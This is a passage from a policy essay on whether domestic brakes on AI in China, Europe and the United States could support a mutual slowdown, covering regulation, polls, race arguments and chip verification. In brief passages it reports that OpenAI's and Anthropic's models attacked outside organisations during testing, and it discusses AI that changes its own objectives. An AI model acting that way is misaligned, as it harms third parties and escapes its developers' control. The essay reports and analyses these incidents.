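Wang argues that the calm is misleading. Censors have removed articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools and others that warned of AI lowering the quality of creative work. In 2019 the Tsinghua law professor Lao Dongyan criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway. When she later warned about a national digital identity system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Since 2012 the government has also broken up the independent groups that might have organised a campaign, such as labour activists and human rights lawyers.

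Censorship explains the absence of a movement better than it explains the survey answers. People in China can complain online about scams and lost jobs, and Wang acknowledges that many users find AI tools useful and cheap. KPMG's respondents had little obvious reason to fear answering honestly. Years of mostly favourable news may still have influenced their answers, so the true difference between the countries could be smaller than 34 points. KPMG also didn't ask about speed, and people can think AI does more good than harm and still want it to slow down.

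The lack of organisation probably matters more to Xi than the exact percentage. Americans who disliked data centres could put 41 measures on local ballots, but Chinese people who share their opinion have no such vote, and campaigning would be dangerous. In the earlier payoff game, their unhappiness barely lowers the government's payoff from racing until officials begin to fear unrest. The government can also respond to a grievance before it spreads, as it did with companion chatbots, without letting anyone outside the Party claim a victory.

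### Control without a slowdown

Chinese leaders talk about losing control of AI. In 2025 the Politburo held its first session devoted to AI since 2018, according to AI Safety in China. Xi ended his July 2026 speech by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster cautions that the Chinese word for "control" covers more than an AI system going rogue, and that Mandarin generally uses one word for both safety and security. Chinese leaders also want to protect the Party's control over information.

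In September, China's foreign ministry responded to American calls for a slowdown. Amodei had published his essay on Saturday the 12th, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed with him. On Monday the spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)). The next day he was more measured, calling for stronger safeguards to stop AI "from getting out of control" and saying that no country or company could find effective solutions alone (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026)). In these reports Guo objects to the alarm and to Americans setting the terms, but he doesn't discuss whether slower development would be safer.

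At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, some of China's senior AI advisers rejected US calls to slow frontier research, the South China Morning Post reported (Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and the market should set the pace, rather than a few company chiefs. He suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with strict safety rules and continued innovation.

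Gao would make one exception and restrict systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. Amodei's proposed speed limits on self-improving AI address a similar danger, and the panel agreed that the industry was already dealing with such AI. Gao's exception would be hard to apply, though. Xue Lan, who moderated the discussion, warned that companies might not know in advance that a model would exceed the limits they had set for it.

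## What is slowing AI in Europe, and does it affect the two leaders?

European law already requires developers of the most powerful AI models to look for dangers in advance, which Xue Lan warned companies may fail to do. But Europe has only one well-known developer near the frontier, the French company Mistral, so slowing European labs would hardly change the pace of AI development. Europe matters to the race between the United States and China only if it can influence companies and governments elsewhere.

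### What the AI Act restricts

The European Union (EU), a bloc of 27 countries, passed its AI Act in 2024. The *AI Act* guide from the European Commission, the EU's executive, describes how the law sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and reading workers' emotions. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or assisting in robotic surgery, are legal if the provider meets safety requirements. Chatbots and AI-generated images mostly need only labels or notices, and the Act sets no rules for most other uses.

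These four levels concern deployment. A separate chapter applies to companies that build general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. They must document each model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's law and China's draft export controls.

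According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, developers must also notify the Commission once they know they are building such a model, so the law applies in a limited way during training. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand access to a model, order a company to reduce risks, fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or ask it to withdraw the model from the European market. None of these duties limits how fast companies can develop AI.

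The Act also exempts models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market (IAPP, *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*). Lawyers disagree about how far this exemption goes. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings of the law that would cover models a company uses only internally, and the exemptions that might defeat those readings. Whether the Act covers these models may decide whether Europe can affect frontier development at all.

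The first real test concerns this summer's attacks on outside organisations by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests for more. In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Legal experts doubt that the Act applies, because both incidents happened during testing. If the Commission established that it does, European officials would gain some say over how American labs contain unreleased models.

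### Brussels delays its own law

While the Commission prepared to enforce the rules on models, it also sought to postpone much of the rest. In November 2025 it proposed a "digital omnibus", a single law amending several others, to delay the rules on high-risk uses.

European businesses had asked for this. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, Mistral and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, called for a two-year pause. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had warned in a report for the Commission that heavy regulation was hurting Europe's ability to compete. In November 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, added to the pressure by linking lower steel tariffs to changes in Europe's digital rules. But 127 civil-society groups and trade unions called the omnibus a rollback of digital rights.

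The European Parliament first backed a delay by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. It approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 to 57, but 174 members abstained (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The new law appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July, nine days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

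| Rules | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for products already on sale | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
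| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The official reason for the delay, that technical standards and national regulators were not ready, is true but incomplete. The bodies writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The new law also loosens some duties. For example, a high-risk product that goes on sale before the new deadline is largely exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to launch early.

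Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes mostly cosmetic in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says Brussels has only bought itself time. Even that overstates the effect on frontier labs, because the omnibus didn't postpone their duties. It mainly helped European employers, banks and manufacturers. The one new ban applies to selling or using AI for abusive images and, according to the text, should not stop companies from developing the underlying ability to generate images.

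The delay shows that fear of falling behind can weaken domestic restrictions even in a place that isn't leading in AI. The United States and China have much more to lose, so their restrictions may be at least as fragile.

### Grids, works councils and privacy regulators

Some other constraints on AI in Europe are older than the AI Act and have little to do with AI safety. In Ireland, data centres used 22 percent of metered electricity in 2024, and the grid operator had in effect stopped connecting new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 the regulator allowed new connections again, but only for data centres that provide enough generation or storage to cover their own demand. The Dutch government restricted the largest data centres to a few places in 2022, after a dispute over one that Meta planned at Zeewolde but did not build.

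Labour law gives some European workers a say over AI before their employers adopt it, a right most American workers don't have. German employers need the agreement of their works council, a body that staff elect, to introduce software that can monitor employees. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, near Paris, made a company suspend new AI tools until it had finished consulting its works council.

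Privacy regulators have delayed several American products. Italy's regulator forced ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks in 2023. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU two months late that year, after questions from the Irish regulator. Meta waited almost a year to train its models on Europeans' public posts. In January 2026, the European Commission also began investigating Elon Musk's platform X over its chatbot Grok, under a law on online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

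Each of these measures slowed a product, a building or an employer, but there is no sign that any of them slowed frontier training. American companies can build data centres elsewhere, and the Commission wants to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

European publics are not especially alarmed either. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, about half of people in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, but only about three in ten in Germany were. Europe's strict law probably owes more to its officials and legislators than to public fear.

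### Can Europe's market change what companies do everywhere?

A company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, and may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. It should work well for frontier model safety, because a company trains one model for the whole world, so the tests it runs for European regulators also protect users elsewhere.

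Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice, which lets companies show that they comply with the Act, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). But several of them had published safety policies before the code existed, so Europe's main contribution was to back such promises with fines. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation of New York's law.

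The Brussels effect fails when a company would rather not offer a product in Europe than follow EU rules. Meta has refused to sign the code, and in 2024 it withheld some of its open models from European users. The AI Office is also small, with 145 staff in July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety.

Political retaliation may be a bigger obstacle. When the European Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission should expect a similar reaction if it fines OpenAI or Anthropic.

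Europe also has less influence over Chinese labs. No Chinese company was among the code's first signatories in August 2025. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app that year, but Europeans can still download the company's models and run them on their own computers. European enforcement therefore lowers the payoff from racing mainly for American companies. In the earlier payoff game, lowering only one country's payoff from racing doesn't produce mutual restraint. An American president can also present the rules as a foreign attack.

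### ASML and the machines that make chips

Europe's strongest influence on frontier development comes from ASML, the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. These machines print the circuits on the most advanced chips, and chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea need them to produce the processors that American labs use. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship these machines to China, and since 2023 it has also restricted exports of some older models.

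These controls help explain why Chinese developers are short of chips, but their effect will not last forever. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype of such a machine. The government hoped to make working chips with it by 2028, although people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The Netherlands has restricted sales of ASML's machines to China, largely because the United States asked it to. Since both countries depend on the machines, the Netherlands could in theory make sales to each conditional on restraint by both. But it would struggle to cut off the chipmakers that serve American labs, because the machines contain American parts, including the light source, and Washington can threaten to stop supplying them. Cutting off those chipmakers would also damage ASML and Europe's relations with its main military ally, and no European government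 has proposed it.

In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China retaliated by blocking exports of the company's chips, and European carmakers ran short. ASML's chipmaking machines give Europe power over China's AI, but using that power as Washington wishes makes it harder for Europe to act as a neutral party between the United States and China.

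### Host, tester and broker

Britain, which left the EU in 2020, had some success in getting the United States and China to acknowledge the same danger. In November 2023 it hosted governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park for the first AI safety summit. China attended despite objections from some British politicians, and both it and the United States signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, although the declaration contained no limits.

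The consensus had broken down by the Paris summit in February 2025, where China signed the closing statement and the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned Europeans there against excessive regulation. The organisers called it an "action" summit, and the next one, in New Delhi in 2026, was an "impact" summit.

The safety institutes have lasted better. Britain and the United States each set one up around the time of Bletchley to test frontier models, and in 2024 they published the results of a joint test they had run on a Claude model before its release. That November ten members, including the EU, formed an international network of institutes. China was not a member, so the group best placed to develop shared tests began without one of the two countries that most need to trust the results. The British institute also depends largely on companies' consent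 to see unreleased models.

The EU is again trying to broker a global AI pact, hoping that the midterm elections have weakened Trump, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen thought that working with the new Congress offered an opening but would take time. The EU has so far failed to persuade Trump, and he and Xi set up their dialogue on superintelligence without the EU.

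Critics of European ambitions say this is because a government without frontier developers has little to trade. If the EU offered to slow its own labs, neither Washington nor Beijing would gain much. In Putnam's terms, European concessions can't enlarge the set of agreements that Americans or Chinese would ratify, except perhaps concessions over ASML or access to the European market.

Sweden contributed to the nuclear test ban although it had no tests of its own to trade away, having given up nuclear weapons research by the early 1970s. In 1976 it persuaded the disarmament conference in Geneva to set up a group of seismologists from East and West, including experts from both superpowers. Over the next two decades the group worked out how a worldwide network could detect underground explosions, and tried it out in three large exercises. The monitoring system of the 1996 test-ban treaty grew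 out of this work.

Europe could try something similar with AI. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three advocacy groups and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell ask the EU to build the capacity to verify what labs report about their computing power and test results. They also want Europe to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Europe could do both without a frontier lab of its own, but it would need people who can examine one. The seismologists' network, however, also depended on the nuclear powers wanting a treaty, which took twenty years and the end of the Cold War.

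## Would these brakes reassure a rival or tempt it to race ahead?

Whether Washington and Beijing ever want an AI agreement depends partly on how each interprets the other's domestic brakes. A brake is more likely to reassure a rival if it slows something the rival fears and if nobody can lift it quickly.

| Brake | Where it exists | What it limits | Would the rival care? | How fast could it end? |
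|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release approval | China, the United States, partly the EU | Deployment | Somewhat, if it held back dangerous models | Overnight in Washington or Beijing, months in the EU |
| Training delay | A few American companies | Development | Yes | Whenever the company chooses |
| Data-centre refusal | American towns and states, parts of Ireland and the Netherlands | Both, after a year or more | Yes, if refusals spread | Texas took two months, but ballot bans could last years |
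| Labour protection | China, Germany, France | Deployment | Hardly | One court could depart from another's ruling in China, while European labour law changes slowly |
| Content rules | China, the EU | Deployment | Hardly | Quickly in China, months in the EU |
| Audits and safety reports | Illinois (audits from 2028), California, New York, the EU | Neither directly | Yes, for the information | Slowly, unless Congress overrides the states |

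Washington's main worry is that China will catch up at the frontier, and no Chinese brake addresses it. China appears in three of the table's six rows, all about deployment, and only its release approvals relate to anything American officials fear. American chip controls do slow Chinese training, but they don't count as Chinese restraint because the United States imposes them.

The United States has release approvals, training delays, data-centre refusals and audits, and Beijing has some reason to care about all four. But the president could end the approvals in a day, a company could end its own training delay just as fast, and the data-centre refusals and audits have had little effect so far.

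Data-centre refusals may matter more to a rival than they seem to. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, then pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. In the paper's model, both countries gain if both hold back, but one that holds back alone is exposed. The deal lasts only while each has time to respond if the other secretly moves ahead. That time shrinks during the pause because both keep adding chips, which would let a cheating country advance faster. If this is right, a pause in training becomes riskier every year unless something also limits computing power. Local refusals to host data centres could help limit it, but at present only Americans are refusing on a large scale.

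### The fear of losing

Bessent argued forcefully against slowing down, telling a Breitbart event on 8 September that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI and that there would be "no day after tomorrow", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). An official who believes this would accept almost any number of lost votes rather than slow down alone.

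His argument against a pause was narrower. He said America couldn't pause because China wouldn't, which leaves open what he would do if China did. The Center for American Progress also noticed this, and thought Chinese cooperation might or might not change his mind. He is describing an assurance game if it would, and a prisoner's dilemma if he would race regardless. A week later he said the United States was open to talks with China on "avoiding shared risks", while the administration still rejected any slowdown (Curi and Caputo (2026), in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*).

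Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, made a similar argument that month. He told CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). He also wanted Congress to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). On 15 September he told journalists that America would lose its edge under a moratorium, with serious consequences for national security.

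But Johnson left room for other brakes. According to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), he said companies could slow down voluntarily, and he favoured independent auditors and more transparency from developers. He rejected a transnational regulator but expected Trump and Xi to "keep tabs and make commitments to one another". Johnson's version of the race argument therefore rules out a government-imposed slowdown but not audits or company delays, though his party has since lost its majority.

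### How companies use the China argument

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to outrun its adversary, and argues that officials and AI companies use national-security language to promote it. When Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, announced a 2025 hearing, he said that America should "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations."

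The argument that regulation would help China predates ChatGPT. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would leave the country behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times while arguing for faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules.

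People have used the AI race with China to justify opposite policies. Biden's officials cited it as a reason to restrict chip sales to China, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Some people making these arguments surely believe them. Transformer isn't neutral either, since its main funder is a foundation focused on global catastrophic risks.

The China argument can make a local grievance look like a foreign plot. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, has claimed, much as Trump has, that Chinese propaganda was trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres. The argument also weakens people in China who want limits, so Putnam's "reverberation" works against restraint here. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global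 dominance". A Chinese participant told the meeting that this line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

### Would Americans slow down if China didn't?

Large majorities of Americans favor caution when poll questions leave China out. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in late September 2026, 86 percent of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9 percent opposed. Given four options for the pace of development, 30 percent chose stopping powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

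In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI to manage the risks and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten preferred the careful approach, and two in ten preferred rapid progress (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The question made caution fairly easy to choose, because it didn't present losing America's lead as a consequence.

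In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter AI rules even if those rules might mean ceding the lead to China, and a majority still chose the rules (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Even with that risk stated, more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. But in the firm's 2025 survey, a majority had also wanted to protect America's lead and slow China down. Swartz concludes that voters want both safety and the lead, and put safety first when they have to choose. "Stricter rules" could mean many things, though, and most of the rules in force today don't slow frontier training.

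Other polls show strong support for US leadership in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of 2,000 Americans surveyed in spring 2025 rated its importance at least 6 out of 10. Just as many rated their worry about China leading at least that high. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 percent of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 called American leadership extremely or very important, and another 34 percent called it somewhat important. Together they make up 77 percent, close to RAND's figure, so the two polls probably measured much the same opinion. RAND saw its result as support for the White House's aim of dominance, but it didn't ask what people would give up to lead.

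An older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, gives the best measure of how far the China argument moves people. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader, 33 percent wanted policies to develop AI as quickly as possible, up 14 points from when the pollsters first asked. That is a big shift, but two-thirds still didn't choose top speed. In the same poll, 74 percent didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI, which would be a serious obstacle to ratifying one.

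Many Americans don't think AI is helping them compete with China. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 43 percent expected AI to have a negative impact on "U.S. competition with China" and only 5 percent a positive one. The wording is ambiguous, so some respondents may have meant that competition would become fiercer. The same researchers found that opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent in about four months, so appeals to beat China don't seem to have stopped that opposition from growing. Pew found that three times as many people thought China was ahead in AI as thought the United States was.

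These averages probably overstate the pressure on Trump, because the voters he most needs are the ones who care most about leading in AI. In Pew's survey, 54 percent of Republicans and people who lean Republican called leading in AI extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent on the Democratic side. The figure was 56 percent among people aged 65 or over and 26 percent among those under 30.

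*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of opinion in seven countries, found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulating it, while political ideology made no difference. A frightening accident might therefore quickly make racing ahead harder for leaders of any party to defend at home.

If Change Research is right, most American voters would object to racing even if China raced too. Their pressure would then be more likely to last, but also easier for Beijing to exploit. Neither Fox News nor Change Research gave voters the option of a slowdown that China would join, so their results don't show how many of the people who chose racing would accept a mutual limit.

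### How each side reads the other's slowdown

When American executives and officials argued over a slowdown in September, commentators in both countries concluded that it would be bad for their own side. Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times that supporters of a slowdown and opponents of a moratorium both wanted to contain China and preserve American hegemony (Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said no company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

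The experts were mostly trade and telecoms specialists, speaking to a newspaper that was unlikely to print the opposite view. But Qi had one strong piece of evidence. In his plan for a slowdown, Amodei also called for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese readers could reasonably conclude that he wanted China to slow down more than America. Anthropic's training delay in November weakens Ma's prediction, but the delay was only six weeks.

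In the American version of this argument, a US slowdown gives Beijing a chance to get ahead. Leavy argues that there are two ways to win at AI, by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. The plan calls for an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. China leads in open-weight models, and people downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model, three billion times in six months. On this view, the United States should remove the brake.

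McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, makes a more careful version of this argument in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He thinks Beijing fears falling further behind more than it fears dangerous models in the wrong hands, so it won't accept real limits while it believes it can catch up. He put the gap at eight months and thought much tighter chip controls could stretch it to 18 or 24. Beijing might then want limits on American AI badly enough to accept some itself, and would fear being caught cheating.

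The INF Treaty gives McGuire some support, since Gorbachev scrapped the SS-20s only after NATO had deployed its own missiles. But McGuire assumes that an America two years ahead would still want to limit its own AI. Beijing would also see a campaign to widen the lead as the containment that the experts in Global Times described. And the gap has probably shrunk since he wrote. According to a JPMorgan analysis that Qi quotes, Chinese models released over the summer came close to the American frontier.

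State regulation of AI companies might instead reassure Beijing. Around the start of September, Chinese state television published a post that many observers took as Beijing's conditions for AI talks. The post said that before asking China to restrict models, the United States should investigate its own companies and have third parties audit them. The Center for American Progress points out that state attorneys general are already investigating OpenAI and that Illinois will require audits. If Beijing meant what the post said, the state laws that Trump has tried to override would help his negotiators. But Beijing may not have meant it, since the post also attacked Anthropic, and a government can always say that a condition hasn't quite been met.

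The Center for American Progress also suspects that Beijing thinks its own labs are under control and mostly fears that an American lab will rush out a model nobody can control. If so, a brake on American releases would reassure Beijing. The think tank infers Beijing's view mainly from the Communist Party's interest in staying in power. It also cites a speech in which Xi called for AI to stay under human control, but the passage it quotes doesn't mention American labs.

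Whether China sees a brake as a threat seems to depend largely on whether it comes with a demand. Amodei's proposed slowdown calls for limits on China, so Chinese commentators call it containment. Refusing a local data centre or passing an audit law places no demands on Beijing. Such brakes are the least likely to alarm Beijing, but they are also the easiest for American hawks to describe as giving something away for nothing.

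### Is China running the same race?

The fear of losing would be less justified if China weren't trying to reach superintelligence first. Transformer notes that the AI Plus plan never mentions superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most kinds of work. China's latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" towards general AI, and the government hasn't pooled the country's chips for a single large effort. The Chinese developer Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

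*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, so the two sources aren't independent. Similarly, Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, reports that an unnamed expert from a leading Chinese university told a meeting in Tokyo that AGI interests some people in China but doesn't drive Party policy, and that the government worries a lot about disruption.

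There are reasons to doubt that China is staying out of a race to build AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. The triple-risk paper's claim covers only what China says and does in public, and the Soviet germ-weapons programme shows how much a closed state can hide. A country short of advanced chips would concentrate on cheap, useful applications even if it wanted to win a race.

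Public opinion gives Xi little reason to hold back on AI. The Jamestown Foundation reports that 80 percent of Chinese students in one survey agreed that AI would do more good than harm. Thirty-one percent wanted the government to regulate it and 6 percent didn't, but Beijing already regulates AI.

In the payoff game, when the domestic cost of racing, *d*, is between 1 and 2, a government holds back if its confidence in the rival's restraint is above 2 − *d*. The American government seems to face too little pressure to be in that range. Most voters want caution even if it shrinks America's lead somewhat, but Trump's supporters care more about winning, and officials who say nothing else would matter if America lost have in effect raised the domestic cost needed for restraint far higher. The Chinese government faces even less public pressure, but it might hold back at the frontier anyway, because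 it seems to expect less from getting to superintelligence first and has its own fear of disorder. Both of these judgments are guesses. A Democratic Congress or a serious accident could raise the American cost of racing, and a Chinese model that took the lead could lower it. China's apparent restraint may only reflect a shortage of chips, in which case it would end with the shortage.

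## Could each side check that the other was holding back?

American officials can't tell whether Chinese labs are holding back by choice or are short of chips, and Chinese officials couldn't tell whether an American lab that announced a pause had stopped. Verification, meaning checks that each side is keeping to agreed limits, could resolve both uncertainties, but a rival with enough access to confirm a promise can also see other things.

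The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is monitoring. It must reveal enough about a country's weapons to show that the country is complying, but not so much that it puts the country in danger. Often no amount of monitoring does both, so rivals keep arming even though a deal would leave both better off. Coe and Vaynman draw their evidence from Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War superpowers. The arms races in these three cases account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries.

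Iraq is the clearest case. In 1991 Saddam Hussein's government secretly destroyed the chemical and biological weapons it had not declared to the United Nations, yet it spent years obstructing the UN inspectors who could have confirmed this. Full access would have helped to clear Iraq, but it would also have made Saddam easier to kill. The inspectors wanted to search buildings that belonged to the security services guarding him, and American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services. When the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, the security services were among the targets.

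Inspection is also a problem for weak countries, because it can expose their weakness. In the early 1930s British ministers resisted international inspection partly because it would have shown how short of munitions Britain was, and Khrushchev feared that test-ban inspectors would expose similar Soviet weakness. Satellites later reduced this problem for missile silos, because each superpower could count the other's silos without entering its bases.

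An inspector who reads a lab's code to check the size of a training run also sees the lab's most valuable secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency–security trade-off in their Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), and consider it the central political difficulty for some AI agreements.

### What domestic rules already show a rival

Rivals learn some things about each other without inspections. Chinese officials could try to check Anthropic's six-week training delay using only what American and European rules require companies to disclose.

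Chinese officials could learn from the safety frameworks California requires companies to publish which dangers Anthropic tests for and what it promises to do about them, but not what it is currently training. Incident reports go to state officials, and California exempts them from its public-records law. Illinois's audits don't start until 2028. The federal review of new models would help even less. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), developers can hand over a nearly finished model up to 30 days before release, and a person who knew of the briefing said officials had not clearly defined which models count. Even if Chinese officials obtained the rules, they would learn only about releases.

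The EU's AI Act requires developers to record how much computing power they used to train a model, and the AI Office can ask for the figure. But the office has to keep these documents confidential, so European officials may know the size of an American training run while Chinese officials can only guess.

Planning and power records are probably the most useful to a rival. An American data centre developer files permit applications and asks for a grid connection, and opponents then argue about the details in public. Anyone can learn where the building will be, how many megawatts it will use and roughly when it will open, which is enough to estimate how much computing power a company will have next year. The records don't show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay, so its data centres may have used about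 as much electricity as before.

American officials have less information. China's internet regulator publishes lists of registered AI services available to the public, naming each product and its company. The lists leave out unreleased models and the chips used to train them. Satellites can photograph a Chinese data centre under construction, but local residents can rarely oppose it publicly.

American restraint is therefore easier to see than Chinese restraint, though neither is easy to see at the frontier. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the group behind the Oxford report, warns that countries might refuse to regulate their own companies unless they can see rivals doing the same. Washington could more easily justify refusing on these grounds than Beijing could, because it can see less of its rival's restraint.

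### Counting the chips

Proposals for better checks usually start with chips, because they are physical objects and very few factories can make the best ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the options. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that favours an international halt to frontier development, and assumes that a cheating government might spend billions of dollars on hiding its violations.

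Under Scher and Thiergart's simplest scheme, each government declares its AI data centres and lists the chips inside. Inspectors check a random sample against the list, install cameras and watch the gates so that nobody can remove chips unnoticed. Fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the production line. Millions of older chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central effort to track them.

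Their estimates of readiness, from November 2024, cover the technology and take political will for granted.

| Method | What it would show | Time until ready |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | New data centres and chip factories, but hardly which data centres hold AI chips | Under 1 year |
| Registry of owners and locations | Where each declared chip should be | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips on site | Whether the declared chips are there | Under 1 year |
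| Joint monitoring of gates | Whether chips enter or leave | Under 2 years |
| Secure processor fitted beside each chip | Location, and possibly what the chip is doing | 1 to 2 years, then about a year to produce and fit |
| Chips that answer signals from servers around the world | Rough location | 2 to 4 years |

The methods that would be ready first need the most access. A government that won't admit inspectors would have to wait for the technology in the last two rows, and would then have to trust it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chips contained ways to track or disable them, after members of Congress had proposed location tracking for exported chips. Harack and colleagues write that such suspicions are hard to settle because nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They prefer separate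 devices elsewhere in the data centre, for example in its network equipment. These can use older manufacturing methods, so the two countries could make them together, perhaps after only several months of focused work.

### What the chips are doing

Inspectors who had counted the chips would still need to know what the chips were being used for. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a ban on training runs above a certain size.

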